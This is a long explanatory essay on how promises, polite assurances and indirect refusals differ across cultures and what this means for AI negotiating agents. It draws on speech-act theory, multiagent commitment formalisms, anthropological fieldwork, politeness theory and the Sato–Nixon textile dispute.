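# Promises and Truces Across Cultures: How AI Negotiators Should Interpret and Keep Them

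## What is a commitment, and which parts of it can differ between cultures?

A commitment is an obligation that one party owes another to do something, often only once some condition is met. People take on commitments when they promise, sign a contract or agree to a truce. Sometimes they do so without saying anything, and custom supplies the terms. The ways people make commitments vary with language, trade, region and social circle. This variation now matters for AI systems too, because they have begun to negotiate. An AI negotiator is an AI system that makes, receives, conveys or interprets commitments, either for a principal (the person, firm or government it acts for) or between parties.

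Suppose a supplier writes to a buyer's AI agent, "We will do our best to deliver by the 30th." Without the parts, the buyer's production line will stop early the next month, so the agent has to decide what the supplier means. The sentence could be a promise to deliver, softened out of modesty, a promise only to try, or a polite warning that the parts will be late. If the agent takes it as a promise to deliver and cancels the backup order, the buyer's factory may end up idle. If the agent takes it as a warning and buys elsewhere, it may insult a supplier who meant to deliver on time and would have done so.

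### Searle's conditions for a promise

Philosophers and linguists usually start from an analysis by John Searle, an American philosopher of language. Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, proposed nine conditions, each necessary and together sufficient, for a speaker to have made a sincere promise to a hearer:

1. Normal conditions for speech hold. Both parties know the language, nobody is joking or acting in a play, and the speaker is not under duress or threat.
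2. The speaker expresses some definite content, here that the parts will arrive by the 30th.
3. That content is a future act of the speaker's own. A supplier cannot promise that customs will clear a container, only that it will see to the matter. Refraining counts as an act, so a halt to fighting qualifies.
4. The hearer would prefer the act to happen, and the speaker believes this. The condition separates promises from threats. A teacher who "promises" a lazy student a failing grade is, for Searle, giving a warning.
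5. It is not obvious to both of them that the speaker will do the act anyway. A happily married man who promises not to desert his wife next week is likely to worry her.
6. The speaker intends to do the act.
7. The speaker intends the utterance to place him under an obligation to do it. Searle calls this the essential condition.
8. The speaker intends the hearer to recognise the intentions in 6 and 7, and to recognise them because people conventionally use that sentence to convey them.
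9. Under the rules of the dialect that speaker and hearer speak, the sentence is correct and sincere exactly when the other eight conditions hold.

The supplier's sentence meets conditions 4 and 5, since the buyer wants the parts and cannot take them for granted. It is less clear whether it meets condition 3, because the promised act could be delivering or only trying to, and whether it meets condition 7. It is also unclear what "do our best" means in the dialect. Searle deliberately limited his analysis to explicit promises and left out hints and elliptical phrases, which are a large part of what negotiators exchange. He also conceded in *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969) that an act can fail a condition and still succeed, so the list is not a mechanical test. Condition 1 seems an especially awkward fit for truces, since each side usually stops shooting partly because of what the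 other could do to it.

Searle wanted insincere promises to count as promises. To cover both sincere and insincere ones, he replaced the sincerity condition (condition 6) with a weaker one, which requires only that the speaker take responsibility for intending the act, whether or not he does intend it. Ogleznev (2019), in *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?*, rejects this change and argues that without the intention there is no promise. Searle's version seems better for negotiation, because a rule that frees a promisor who never meant to keep the promise would reward bad faith, and the buyer's agent cannot verify what the supplier intends.

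In condition 9, Searle assumes that the two parties speak one dialect with one set of rules for promising, and this assumption matters more here than any of the others. The anthropologist Michelle Rosaldo went further, objecting that Searle had mistaken an English-speaking idea of the sincere individual for a universal one.

### The version for software agents

Computer scientists who design systems of interacting agents needed a definition of commitment that did not depend on the agents' mental states. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh argued that definitions based on beliefs and intentions do not suit most such systems, because different teams build the agents and nobody can determine uniformly what each agent believes or intends. A public record of who owes what to whom avoids this problem, and using it does not require deciding whether a language model intends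 anything.

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, wrote a commitment as C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*), meaning that the promisor *x* owes the promisee *y* that *p* will come about, in the context of a group *G*. (Singh calls the two parties debtor and creditor.) The group supplies the norms that apply, and the parties can appeal to it when they disagree. The promisor creates the commitment and fulfils it by bringing *p* about, or cancels it if the group's policies allow. The promisee or the group can release the promisor, which ends the commitment without either success or failure. Other operations transfer the debt to a new promisor or the claim to a new promisee. Singh held that the clauses for revoking a commitment are as important as those for satisfying it.

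Most promises in a negotiation are conditional. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013) describes what can happen to a conditional commitment. In one example, a customer commits to pay a merchant $100 if the merchant provides the goods. The customer can terminate the commitment by cancelling before the merchant provides the goods, but cancelling afterwards violates it. Payment satisfies the commitment, and if the condition fails, for instance because time runs out, the commitment expires.

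The structure applies directly to language models. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen et al., 2026) uses it for a chat assistant that tells a team member, "Once the agenda is final, I'll book Maple for Friday." The assistant owes that person a room booking as soon as the agenda is final. Only that person, or someone authorised by them or by the operator's policy, can release the assistant from the promise.

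Meneguzzi and colleagues leave the group *G* out of their notation. This is harmless in a purchase protocol that both sides accepted before they began. But when a supplier and a buyer learned to do business in different places, *G* is uncertain, and they can agree on every word while applying the norms of two different groups.

### Five parts that can vary

The formal model lets us identify where parties may disagree, starting with whether an utterance commits anyone at all. Ogleznev recounts research by the linguist Inge Egner on Koma culture in rural Ghana, where someone may answer an invitation with "I will come to the ceremony" while both sides know that the speaker will not come. *The Pragmatics of Promise* (1997), an article on promising in law and philosophy, cites the anthropologist Alessandro Duranti for the claim that a promise in Samoan society requires a public commitment in specific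 social settings. If so, a private assurance would commit the speaker to less than an outsider might think.

A supplier that has clearly committed itself may still disagree with the buyer about what the commitment covers. It may owe delivery or only effort, and "by the 30th" may mean the day the parts leave the warehouse or the day they reach the factory. Singh wanted fulfilment to be judged by facts in the world, and distinguished a commitment to make the sky green from a commitment to make it appear green to the promisee. A supplier that believes it owes the buyer *visible* effort, with daily calls and an engineer on site, has made a commitment closer to the second kind.

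Another part that can differ is the person to whom the promisor owes the act, who need not be the one who benefits. Singh cites a 1961 work's example of Japanese society, where fulfilling obligations to one's children counts as repaying a debt to one's parents. Many families will not fit this generalisation, but the arrangement is possible, and an AI negotiator should be able to represent it. In the delivery case, the supplier may feel bound much more to a purchasing manager it has known for ten years than to the manager's firm. If so, replacing the manager with an AI agent changes the commitment even though the contract stays the same.

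Conditions and excuses mostly go unsaid. Someone who has promised to lend a friend a car need not hand over the keys if the friend is drunk, and no one would write that down. Singh calls a commitment implicit when all the parties take it for granted and so don't need to state it, such as the commitment not to push into a queue at a bus stop. Leaving terms unsaid works only when the parties share the same assumptions. A supplier may assume that a strike at the port excuses a late delivery, while the buyer assumes that competent suppliers plan for strikes.

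The formal model is least detailed about how to repair a breach. In the life cycle that Meneguzzi and colleagues describe, a violated commitment cannot move to any other state, and the closest thing to a remedy is a refund when a customer returns goods. People have more options, such as money, a replacement, a public apology or a private visit from a director. A cheque sent without a call may fully repair the breach for one counterpart but be a second offence to another.

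A single score for how literally to take each counterpart's words would hide disagreements that need different remedies, though it would be simpler. A supplier might treat "we will do our best" as fully binding and still think that a strike cancels it. That supplier would honestly answer yes to "is this a firm promise?", so the negotiator would have to ask about strikes to uncover the disagreement.

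### Face

Such questions can cause a loss of face. In *Interaction Ritual*, the sociologist Goffman (1967) defined face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the line that others take him to be following. A line is the pattern of words and acts by which people express their view of a situation and of everyone in it, including themselves. A supplier that presents itself as reliable claims face in this sense, and a flat "no, we cannot make the 30th" damages that claim. A buyer's agent also damages it by asking for the third time whether the date is certain.

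People also protect each other's face. Goffman observed that participants in an encounter usually go along with how the others present themselves and the situation, and are willing to pay temporary lip service to judgments they do not share. Much vague language in negotiation fits this description. Goffman also expected societies to differ in what self-respect requires, and groups to differ in how strongly their members feel about face.

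Concern for face does not by itself predict whether someone will speak plainly. In Egner's comparison, as Ogleznev reports it, Western speakers protect their face by refusing to promise what they may be unable to do. In some West African settings, however, the hearer takes an open refusal to mean that the speaker does not care about the relationship, and both lose face. An AI negotiator that knows only that a counterpart "cares about face" therefore knows very little about what the counterpart means by "we will do our best."

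### Why a national average says little about one counterpart

A supplier's country is a weak guide to the supplier's values. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that had used Geert Hofstede's cultural-values framework and found that about 80% of the variation in values lies within countries. Hofstede, whose 1980 book made country scores popular, himself found that country explained 4.2% of the variance in survey answers.

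If country accounts for 20% of the variance, knowing a person's country shrinks the typical error of a guess about that person's values by about a tenth, since the square root of 0.8 is 0.89. On Hofstede's figure, the error shrinks by about 2%. Now suppose two countries' averages are far apart, differing by two standard deviations of the country averages. If country accounts for 20% of the variance and scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each country, a random person from the lower-scoring country will still outscore a random person from the higher-scoring one about one time in four.

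Trust and reciprocity are more closely related to promises than values are. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, found the same pattern in them among 80,000 people in 76 countries: substantial differences between countries and larger ones within them. Similar averages can also hide differences between places. In *On the stability of norms and norm-following propensity*, a panel study of adolescents, participants in Northern Ireland and Bogotá held similar normative beliefs on average, but there were more strong egalitarians in Northern Ireland and more egoists in Bogotá.

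Group differences are still real. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a study of 90 societies, found that the moral values shaping everyday rules of conduct vary considerably between them. Culture is best treated as a distribution of practices within a group. An AI negotiator that knows the distribution can work out which readings of the supplier's sentence are plausible enough to ask about, but not which one this supplier has in mind. The supplier's record on the last five deliveries is probably better evidence of that than its location. None of these four studies measured what people think a promise commits them to.

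### Delegates, mediators and advisers

How an AI negotiator should handle an ambiguous commitment depends on its role. A delegate, such as a consumer agent that buys things for its user, negotiates in its principal's place, so it can create commitments as well as misread them. A mediator or translator carries words between parties, and its characteristic error is to change the strength of a commitment. If it renders a seller's "we will do our best" as "we guarantee", the buyer receives a promise the seller never made. An adviser speaks only to its own side, and a human decides what to say to the other. A diplomat's drafting tool is an adviser as long as a human sends the messages.

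Procurement already uses AI systems as both delegates and advisers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts and close deals at scale, while companies are still working out how much authority to give them. The start-up Lio sells both kinds of system. Its chief executive, Vladimir Keil, described them on an investor's podcast in October 2026, which 鲍's *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍* recounts in Chinese. According to Keil, large companies seldom bothered to haggle over purchases below $50,000, and Lio's agents now do. At first a person approves the agent's proposal in every round. As trust grows, customers let it negotiate alone over larger sums, in some cases hundreds of thousands of dollars. For supply contracts worth hundreds of millions, people negotiate and the system advises them. When a supplier asks for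 10% more because oil has risen by 10%, for example, the system tells them that oil-based material makes up only 30% of the part.

Other firms use AI only for advice. The Russian fertiliser producer EuroChem chose an AI platform for about a thousand buyers, and it uses AI to help find substitutes for requested goods and to check market prices. The head of its procurement automation, Olga Ziganshina, explained the limits in a 2026 interview with Коммерсантъ, *Мы сейчас не готовы отдавать принятие решений искусственному интеллекту* ("We are not ready at present to hand decisions to artificial intelligence").

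An AI agent negotiating a small purchase can make or misread commitments. For example, it might tell a supplier that next year's order is as good as placed, a risk the buyer would have avoided by not negotiating. Keil argues that even an imperfect agent carries almost no risk on small purchases, since the alternative was no negotiation at all, but that reasoning holds for the price and not for these commitments.

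## Is promising the same act in every language?

Michelle Rosaldo doubted that everybody has rules for promising like those Searle described. She had lived among the Ilongot of northern Luzon, in the Philippines, and found no close counterpart there to what English speakers call promising. Linguists and anthropologists still disagree about what her finding means, partly because they have not all been arguing about the same thing.

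### Missed appointments among the Ilongot

Some of Rosaldo's evidence came from her own disappointments. When Ilongot friends missed appointments with her, she got angry. They responded by talking about gifts that might calm her anger, not about a commitment they had broken.

In *The things we do with words* (1982), Rosaldo interpreted such episodes in light of Ilongot ideas about speech. Most modern theorists, she wrote, think of language as a tool for expressing thoughts or referring to things. Ilongots think of it first as action, and they see the command as the best example of a speech act. They care less about what a speaker personally means than about the social setting in which people hear the words.

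Someone who takes promising as the model of a speech act will ask whether the speaker means it. That question hardly comes up when an aunt sends her nephew to fetch water, because her command works through who she is to him. This is why Rosaldo objected that Searle had generalised a local ideal of sincerity.

It is less clear how much she was denying. Duranti (2014), in *The invention of promising in the Samoan translation of the Bible*, summarises her claim as saying that the Ilongot had no notion of promise, "or at least not" one whose conditions lie in the privacy of people's minds. The missed appointments fit both versions of the claim. If the Ilongot had no notion of promise at all, they would have no way to take on an obligation by speaking. But if they lacked only the private, psychological version, they might still bind themselves all the time by saying the right thing in front of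 the right people, without ever asking what anyone intended.

### Two promises in West Africa

Inge Egner, who gave the earlier example of an invitation both sides know is empty, worked for two decades as a linguist and Bible translator in Ivory Coast. In *Intercultural aspects of the speech act of promising* (Egner, 2006), she set out to explain why Africans and Westerners so often misunderstand each other over promises. She agreed with Rosaldo that the close tie between promising and sincerity comes from Western cultural premises, and that speakers with other premises need not observe it. But she did find a binding promise, though it takes more work to make.

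On Egner's account, people commonly use a promise to end a conversation politely. In an invented example, a man asks his neighbour to help him mend a roof, and the neighbour says he will come on Saturday. This lets them part on good terms, but it may do nothing more. If the man really needs the help, he keeps talking. He might ask what time, who will bring the ladder and whether the neighbour's brother is free as well. Egner calls this a verbal negotiation, and it can add commitment to a promise that had none. A Westerner who hears "I will come on Saturday" and leaves satisfied has missed this negotiation.

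Egner also looked at the verbs that speakers of several West African languages use for such exchanges. Searle sorted speech acts into five classes, including assertives, which state how things are, and commissives, which bind the speaker. Egner found that the verbs for the polite promise and the verbs for the binding one belong to different classes. English has a similar contrast between "he said he'd come" and "he gave his word", though English speakers would not normally call the first a promise.

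The verbs are Egner's best evidence. An outsider who watches people fail to turn up can only guess whether they ever felt bound. If the speakers use different sorts of verb for the two events, they are drawing the distinction themselves, not having it imposed by the linguist. It also follows that they have a notion of a binding promise. She describes a difference between two conventions for making one.

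### Is an uncommitted promise a promise?

Regina Blass, a linguist who has worked for decades as a translation consultant in Africa, accepts that people make these polite promises but rejects Egner's explanation. Blass (2012), in *Intercultural aspects of the speech act of promising from a relevance theoretic…*, reads Egner as claiming that someone can promise without any commitment. Blass considers this impossible because promising is an institutional act, like marrying or resigning, and commitment is part of what it is, so a speaker who takes on no commitment has not promised but done something else.

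Blass uses relevance theory, which holds that hearers look for an interpretation worth the effort of finding it. Relevance theorists hold that people constantly stretch or narrow the meanings of words to suit the occasion. A diner who sends back a steak because it is "raw" usually means that it is underdone. Blass argues that PROMISE can be stretched in the same way, into a concept she writes as PROMISE*. This concept covers merely saying that one will do something, makes commitment optional, and includes politeness and saving face.

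Part of the disagreement between Egner and Blass is only about terminology. Both think the polite promise and the binding promise are different illocutionary acts, that is, different things that people do in speaking. They differ over whether the polite one should be called promising, but the answer doesn't change what a neighbour in Ivory Coast owes his friend.

Egner and Blass also disagree about how a hearer can tell which kind of promise he has received. According to Blass, Egner thinks that the wording marks a committed promise most of the time. Blass thinks that the hearer relies on ordinary comprehension, taking the path of least effort and stopping once he finds what he expected the speaker to be telling him. This may describe two old neighbours well, but it also describes the foreigner, who has different expectations, reaches the binding reading first, and stops there. Blass's theory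 can therefore explain the misunderstanding, but it doesn't help the foreigner avoid it. If Egner is right about the wording, the foreigner can learn what to listen for. The disagreement is about a matter of fact, and recordings of promises, matched with what people later did and how others reacted, would help to show which of them is closer to the truth.

Blass also claims, with less support, that uncommitted promises are rooted in shame-oriented cultures, which need such face-saving devices more than guilt-oriented cultures do. Testing this would require a measure of a community's shame orientation that does not count polite promises as a sign of shame. The claim also does not easily explain why many English speakers end a chance meeting with "we must have lunch" and then never mention lunch again.

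### Promises in recorded Mandarin conversation

Egner and Rosaldo were long-term residents who reported what people around them did. Zhou (2022), in *Promising and Commitment to Future Actions in Mandarin Conversation*, used recordings of telephone calls, face-to-face conversations, and a television programme in the southern Chinese city of Nanning on which journalists question officials. Zhou analysed them using conversation analysis, which studies talk turn by turn, including pitch, gaze and gesture.

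Zhou found that speakers who have not yet met an existing obligation prefer to make promises about it in first position, before anyone asks. Suppose Li owes Chen a document and is late with it. Saying unasked that it will come tomorrow is what Zhou would call a first-position promise, while saying so only after Chen asks puts the promise in second position. ("Preference" here means a regular pattern in the talk, regardless of what the speakers privately like.) Friends and relatives follow this pattern, as do officials facing journalists. The exceptions include promises that Zhou classes as passive-aggressive.

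This does not fit the usual philosophical picture well. The entry on promises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, at least on first reflection, a promise seems to create an obligation immediately, by an act of will. But Li already had the obligation before speaking. The promise acknowledges the debt and reassures Chen, and it probably counts for more because Chen did not have to ask. English speakers also promise to do what they already owe. "I haven't forgotten, you'll have it tomorrow" creates a new deadline at most. A theory that starts from a promise between two people with no history will miss a large part of what promises do.

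Zhou also found that commitment comes in degrees. Speakers make big promises where failure would have severe consequences and small commitments where it would not, which Zhou calls a principle of proportionality. Giving an exact time can signal commitment, and speakers can strengthen a commitment by repeating it or by stressing the modal verb *huì* ("will"). The verb *kěyǐ* ("can") and the particle *ba* at the end of an utterance also modify its force. Speakers can adjust a commitment as the conversation goes on, so a hearer who writes down only the first sentence may record the wrong strength.

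Zhou lists "conventional promises" with vague references to time, which Mandarin speakers make shortly before a conversation ends and which look very much like Egner's polite promise. If people in Ivory Coast, China and England all use an unspecific promise to end a conversation gracefully, the habit is unlikely to be distinctively African. The places may still differ in how specific a promise can be while remaining empty. A Koma speaker who says "I will come to the ceremony" has named an event with a date, so a foreigner is much more likely to rely on that than on "We must have lunch", which names no day.

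### Samoa and the missionaries' problem

God makes promises throughout the Bible, so the Protestant missionaries who translated it into Samoan in the nineteenth century needed a word for promising. Keisalo (2016), reviewing Duranti's work, describes this as a bit of a dilemma, because promising was central to the Bible and to the languages it came from, but not to Samoan.

Duranti concluded that no Samoan word corresponds to "promise", according to VoegelinView's review of his book *The Anthropology of Intentions* (2015). He looked for an equivalent in dictionaries, the missionaries' letters and journals, and both Testaments, comparing the Samoan with the Hebrew and Greek. The book, the fuller study, also examines non-Christian Samoan texts, oaths and public announcements.

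Duranti had studied how Samoans assign responsibility. In April 1979 the participants in a *fono*, a formal meeting of chiefs and orators, considered the case of a person named Loa after something went wrong that nobody had intended. Danziger (2017) writes in *Toward an anthropology of intersubjectivity* that the accusers' blame did not depend on whether they thought the fault was intentional. Duranti discusses the case under the heading of absolute liability, a legal term for responsibility that holds regardless of intent.

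The case matters for promising because it separates intention from obligation, which Searle's analysis ties together. Loa's accusers took little interest in intentions, yet they were stricter than a system that accepts "I didn't mean it" as an excuse. Danziger gives a similar example from the Mopan Maya of Central America, who believe that false speech does material harm whatever the speaker had in mind, and so are unwilling to speak when unsure of their facts. A Mopan speaker who declines to name a day may therefore be showing great respect for the spoken word.

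### What became of Rosaldo's argument

Duranti places her paper within a trend in the anthropology of the late 1970s and early 1980s, when several scholars were attacking the idea that meaning starts in the individual mind. He shares much of the criticism but does not want to give up intentions altogether. His recordings gave him a reason for caution, because they showed that what people say about other minds can differ from what they do in conversation. In some societies where earlier scholars had assumed that people avoided guessing at others' intentions, he recorded people doing it.

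Danziger thinks that Duranti's case against Searle is convincing and that his own replacement theory is open to some of the same objections from Samoa. She adds a limit on the whole line of argument. Reports of cultures that disregard intentions have sometimes been startling, but none has described interactions so foreign that an outsider could not recognise them as interactions. The effects have always been partial and have depended on context. (They are not confined to distant places, either. She cites experiments in which middle-class Americans failed to take account of quite simple facts about what the other person could see or know.)

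Danziger's own proposal, which she calls a quick sketch, has three levels. The lowest is an unconscious assumption of sociality that all humans share and that makes any interaction possible. The middle level is everyday dealing with particular people, who may be hiding something or lying. The highest is the conventions a community uses to make people trustworthy in spite of that. At this level, Danziger would look at whether a culture prefers solemn oaths or sincere promises, and whether it gives moral credit to someone who tried and failed.

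Oaths and promises are then two ways to let people rely on one another without knowing what the other is thinking. A community that relies on promises asks the speaker to be sincere, while one that relies on oaths may ask for a form of words, witnesses or a curse. The sketch has no data of its own, but it explains how Rosaldo could be right about promises even if the Ilongot could rely on one another.

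### The word, the act and the obligation

"Is promising universal?" combines three questions, about vocabulary, procedure and what people owe each other. There is much better evidence on some of these than on others.

The lack of a Samoan word for promising does not show that Samoans lacked the act, since even in English the word and the act can occur without each other. An English speaker can be bound by saying "I'll be there at six", and in Searle's example, a teacher who "promises" a student a failing grade is only giving a warning. The missing word may still have practical effects. English speakers who want to be certain can ask "do you promise?", but people whose language has no such verb have to get that assurance another way.

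There is much better evidence for variation in what a speaker has to do to become bound. In Egner's account, a bare statement of intention may not be enough, and the parties have to keep talking. Mandarin speakers match the strength of the commitment to the stakes. According to the earlier claim about Samoa, the commitment has to be public. These differences resemble those between a market where a handshake completes a sale and one that requires a signature. Both markets have sales, but a newcomer can badly misjudge when a sale is complete.

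The remaining question is whether the obligation is universal. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, promissory obligations differ from a duty such as not harming people in two ways: we owe them only to those we have promised, and we are free not to take them on. To show that promising is not universal in this sense, one would have to find a community whose members cannot choose to owe a particular person a particular future act. Egner describes people who can. Neither Duranti's findings on Samoan vocabulary nor the case of Loa shows that such a community exists. Rosaldo's Ilongot come closest, but whether they qualify depends on what the gifts were for.

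Perhaps her friends thought they owed her nothing, but that it would be wise to placate her because she was angry. Or perhaps they accepted that they had wronged her and offered compensation in the customary way. Keisalo mentions a suggestion by the anthropologist Joel Robbins that favours the second reading: where people do not consider language reliable, they may rely more on exchange or ritual. A gift would then serve the purpose that an apology does elsewhere. It would help to know whether the friends would have brought a gift if she had not been angry, whether other Ilongots criticised them for staying away, and whether she could have excused them beforehand and so made the gift unnecessary. If so, that would point to an obligation owed to her, with its own form of repair.

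A promise made to an outsider is harder to interpret, even where insiders agree completely. Some philosophers hold that promises bind because they lead others to expect something. On that view, the polite promise to mend a roof creates no obligation between neighbours who both expect nothing to come of it. But the same words do create an expectation in a newly arrived foreigner, and a speaker who notices this may owe at least a warning. Other philosophers think that promises bind because a social practice makes them binding, and they would have to say whose practice governs the exchange. The fieldwork doesn't settle that, because it is a question about what people should do when two practices meet.

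### What this kind of evidence can support

One well-described case is enough to refute a universal claim, so the fieldworkers' small samples are not a problem for that purpose. If Searle's theory requires every promise to involve a recognised intention, a single community that binds people without asking about intentions counts against it. Showing that a community *lacks* something is far harder. Suppose one exchange in a hundred contains a binding promise, and exchanges are independent. An observer who follows 100 exchanges will see no binding promise about 37% of the time, and one who follows 300 will see none about 5% of the time. The real odds are probably worse, because people save their most serious commitments for marriages, debts and the settling of feuds, which a visitor may seldom witness. Long residence, which Rosaldo and Egner both had, is the best protection against this error,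 but it does not rule it out.

Other researchers can check an analysis against recordings, but not against a fieldworker's memory. Zhou's recordings can show how Mandarin speakers make commitments and where in a conversation they make them. Finding out whether they make commitments more often than Spanish speakers do would require comparable Spanish recordings, coded in the same way.

The fieldworkers' position also affects what they see. Egner and Blass both came to the subject through translation work, and Duranti drew much of his Samoan evidence from missionaries' Bibles and dictionaries. Translators are well placed to notice when a language has no verb for promising. But they are also foreigners, often with status and resources, and people may give them more polite assurances than they give each other. A study of misunderstandings between Africans and Westerners will naturally collect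 the promises that went wrong.

The phrase "the African promise", which Egner herself uses, is therefore risky. Africa has roughly 2,000 languages, and her evidence on verbs comes from several West African ones. The phrase also hides her most useful finding, that the same speakers make both kinds of promise. A lender who knew only the phrase would discount a firm promise from a Ghanaian borrower who had settled the date, the amount and the witnesses. That would be the error Egner was trying to prevent, but in the opposite direction. "The Western promise" is no better, because it presents a philosopher's ideal as a description of how several hundred million people talk.

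Practices of promising also change. Danziger notes that Duranti's work on the history of Samoan words shows how some took on meanings related to intention under the influence of Christianity. Missionaries looked for a Samoan way to promise and, as Duranti's title suggests, invented one. A Samoan who grew up with the missionaries' Bible has had that way of promising available for life, alongside any older forms the family keeps.

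## When is a vague or polite answer meant not to bind?

A buyer asks a supplier for a 10% discount, and the supplier replies that it will look into the matter. Two weeks later the buyer has heard nothing. The supplier may well have meant its reply as a refusal, worded so that both firms could carry on as though the question were still open. Egner's neighbour who says he will come on Saturday does something similar. Such refusals are hard to recognise because people who really are looking into a matter use the same words.

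### How an unspoken refusal protects face

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness, published in 1978, divided Goffman's idea of face in two. EBSCO's *Face-negotiation theory* summarises positive face as the need to be liked and negative face as the desire to act freely. Many ordinary acts damage one or the other, and Brown and Levinson called these face-threatening acts. The request for a discount threatens the supplier's negative face because it pressures the supplier to do something. A flat "no" threatens the buyer's positive face because it suggests that the supplier does not much care what the buyer wants.

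Brown and Levinson proposed that speakers judge how serious a threat is by adding up three things:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the threat, D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much the act counts as an imposition in their culture. Nobody can measure these in units. The formula means only that the act becomes more delicate as D, P or R increases.

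As W rises, speakers move through five options: say the thing bluntly, say it with warmth ("you know we'd love to help"), say it with deference ("I'm terribly sorry, but I'm afraid we can't"), go "off record" by giving a hint with more than one possible reading, or keep quiet. "We will look into it" is off record. If the buyer complains about the refusal, the supplier can truthfully say that it hasn't refused anything.

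Culture can affect all three quantities, but distance and power also change from one conversation to the next. A sales manager in either Osaka or Ohio may say no bluntly to her brother but only hint at it to her largest customer.

### Face-negotiation theory and its main test

Communication scholar Stella Ting-Toomey developed face-negotiation theory to explain why conflict differs across cultures. It holds that people everywhere try to maintain face, but divide their concern differently between their own face and the other person's. She expected people in individualistic cultures, who tend to put their own goals before the group's, to worry more about their own face and argue more forcefully. She expected people in collectivistic cultures to worry more about the other person's face and avoid conflict more. An earlier survey, *Culture, Face Maintenance, and Styles of Handling Interpersonal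 Conflict*, had found more dominating behaviour among Americans than among Japanese and Koreans.

Oetzel and Ting-Toomey (2003), in *Face Concerns in Interpersonal Conflict*, tested whether concern for face links culture to behaviour in conflict. They gave questionnaires to 768 people at universities in China, Germany, Japan and the United States. Each person recalled a conflict with someone of the same gender and ethnic group, then rated statements about it on a five-point scale. The researchers classed Germany and the United States as individualistic, and China and Japan as collectivistic. They measured three styles of handling conflict: dominating, avoiding, and integrating, which means looking for a solution that suits both sides. An unspoken refusal is closest to avoiding.

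People who cared more about their own face reported using a dominating conflict style more, while those who cared more about the other person's face reported using avoiding and integrating styles more. Oetzel and Ting-Toomey concluded that face explains all of culture's influence on dominating and at least part of its influence on the other styles.

Their figures support a weaker claim. The two groups of countries scored almost the same on dominating (3.05 and 3.07), so there was no cultural difference for face to explain, even though face concerns accounted for 19% of the variance and adding culture explained no more. Avoiding averaged 3.03 in China and Japan and 2.16 in Germany and the United States. Country group alone accounted for 17% of the variance in avoiding, and face concerns alone for 8%. When the researchers added face concerns and people's images of themselves to the analysis,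 the coefficient for country group fell only from 0.41 to 0.36, so most of the difference in avoiding must come from something else.

Contrary to the theory, the Chinese and Japanese students also cared slightly more about their own face than the Germans and Americans did. They cared more about their own face than about the other person's. Oetzel and Ting-Toomey suggest that students may represent collectivistic cultures poorly. Some of the scales were also unreliable. Among the Germans, the questions about independence had a reliability of 0.41, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Everyone recalled a conflict within their own ethnic group, so the study cannot show how a Japanese manager treats a German one.

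Like national averages for values, even the large difference in avoidance is of little use in judging one person. A random German or American student would report more avoidance than a random Chinese or Japanese student about a quarter of the time.

### The signs of an indirect refusal

Speakers who refuse off record usually want the hearer to notice eventually, so they leave signs. They put off the decision, leave out a date, add a condition that nobody will check, or change the subject. Many languages have stock phrases for each of these. The table gives literal translations in brackets.

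| Sign | Japanese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | *kentō shimasu* (consideration do), "we'll consider it" | *yánjiū yánjiū* (study study), "we'll look into it" |
| No date | *mata kondo* (again next-time), "another time" | *gǎitiān ba* (change-day + particle), "some other day" |
| Condition | *iketara iku* (if-can-go go), "I'll go if I can" | *yǒu kòng jiù qù* (have free-time then go), "I'll go if I'm free" |
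| Change of subject | *tokoro de* (place at), "by the way" | *duì le* (correct + particle), "oh, by the way" |

People also say all of these things and mean them. A slide deck for business readers on the sharing site Docswell (2026) ranks some of the Japanese phrases. *Kentō shimasu* is often a polite delay or a soft refusal, while *maemuki ni kentō shimasu* ("we'll consider it positively") is more hopeful but still not a firm yes. *Muzukashii desu ne* ("that's difficult") usually means no. But someone who says *ichido mochikaerimasu* ("let me take this back to the office") may just lack the authority to decide. The slides are one person's advice and have no data on how often each reading is right.

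A phrase is evidence of refusal only if people who mean yes use it less often than people who mean no. Suppose 80% of suppliers who intend to refuse say "we'll consider it", and so do 40% of those who are considering the offer. If the two groups are equally common, hearing the phrase raises the chance that the supplier intends to refuse from 50% to 67%. The buyer should start looking for other suppliers but keep this one as an option. A missing date adds less evidence than a buyer might hope, because undecided suppliers will leave it out too.

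The buyer can often learn more from what the supplier does next. If the supplier asks for drawings or names the colleague who will decide, it has begun to work on the request. The buyer can also make refusing easier by asking, "Would a smaller discount on a larger order suit you better?" Asking "Is that a yes or a no?" forces the supplier to choose between lying and giving offence. Even an explicit refusal may not be final, as is sometimes the case in Persian *taarof*.

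### Did "zensho shimasu" mislead President Nixon?

The best-known story about a misread polite answer concerns a meeting in Washington in November 1969. Eisaku Sato, Japan's prime minister, wanted the United States to return Okinawa. President Richard Nixon wanted Japan to limit its textile exports because he had promised to help the American South's textile industry. In the story, Sato replied *zensho shimasu*, roughly "I will deal with it appropriately", which Japanese officials can use when they plan to do very little. The interpreter said "I will do my best", Nixon took this for a promise, and he felt betrayed when no limits followed.

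In *New Perspective on a Legend of Prime Minister Sato's Remark to President Nixon*, Hinoki (2016) examined declassified records in Japanese and English and found that Sato never said *zensho shimasu*. Hinoki thinks other remarks by Sato may have affected Nixon's impression of what Japan had promised.

The historian Osamu Ishii compares the American and Japanese minutes in 石井 (2009), *第2次日米繊維紛争（1969年‒1971年）* ("The second Japan–US textile dispute"). In the American minutes, Sato called keeping promises his creed, vowed to make every effort to reach the agreement Nixon wanted, and said "Please trust me." Nixon answered "Good enough", and they shook hands. In the shorter Japanese minutes, Sato mentioned many difficulties and asked Nixon to trust that he would do his best. Ishii notes that this wording is close to *zensho shimasu* and suspects that the Foreign Ministry edited it afterwards.

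Ishii doubts that the Americans' interpreter, James Wickel, was at fault, because he was evidently very good at his job. That argument is not strong by itself, since good interpreters make mistakes. Wickel also wrote the American minutes, so any mistake he made in the room could reappear there.

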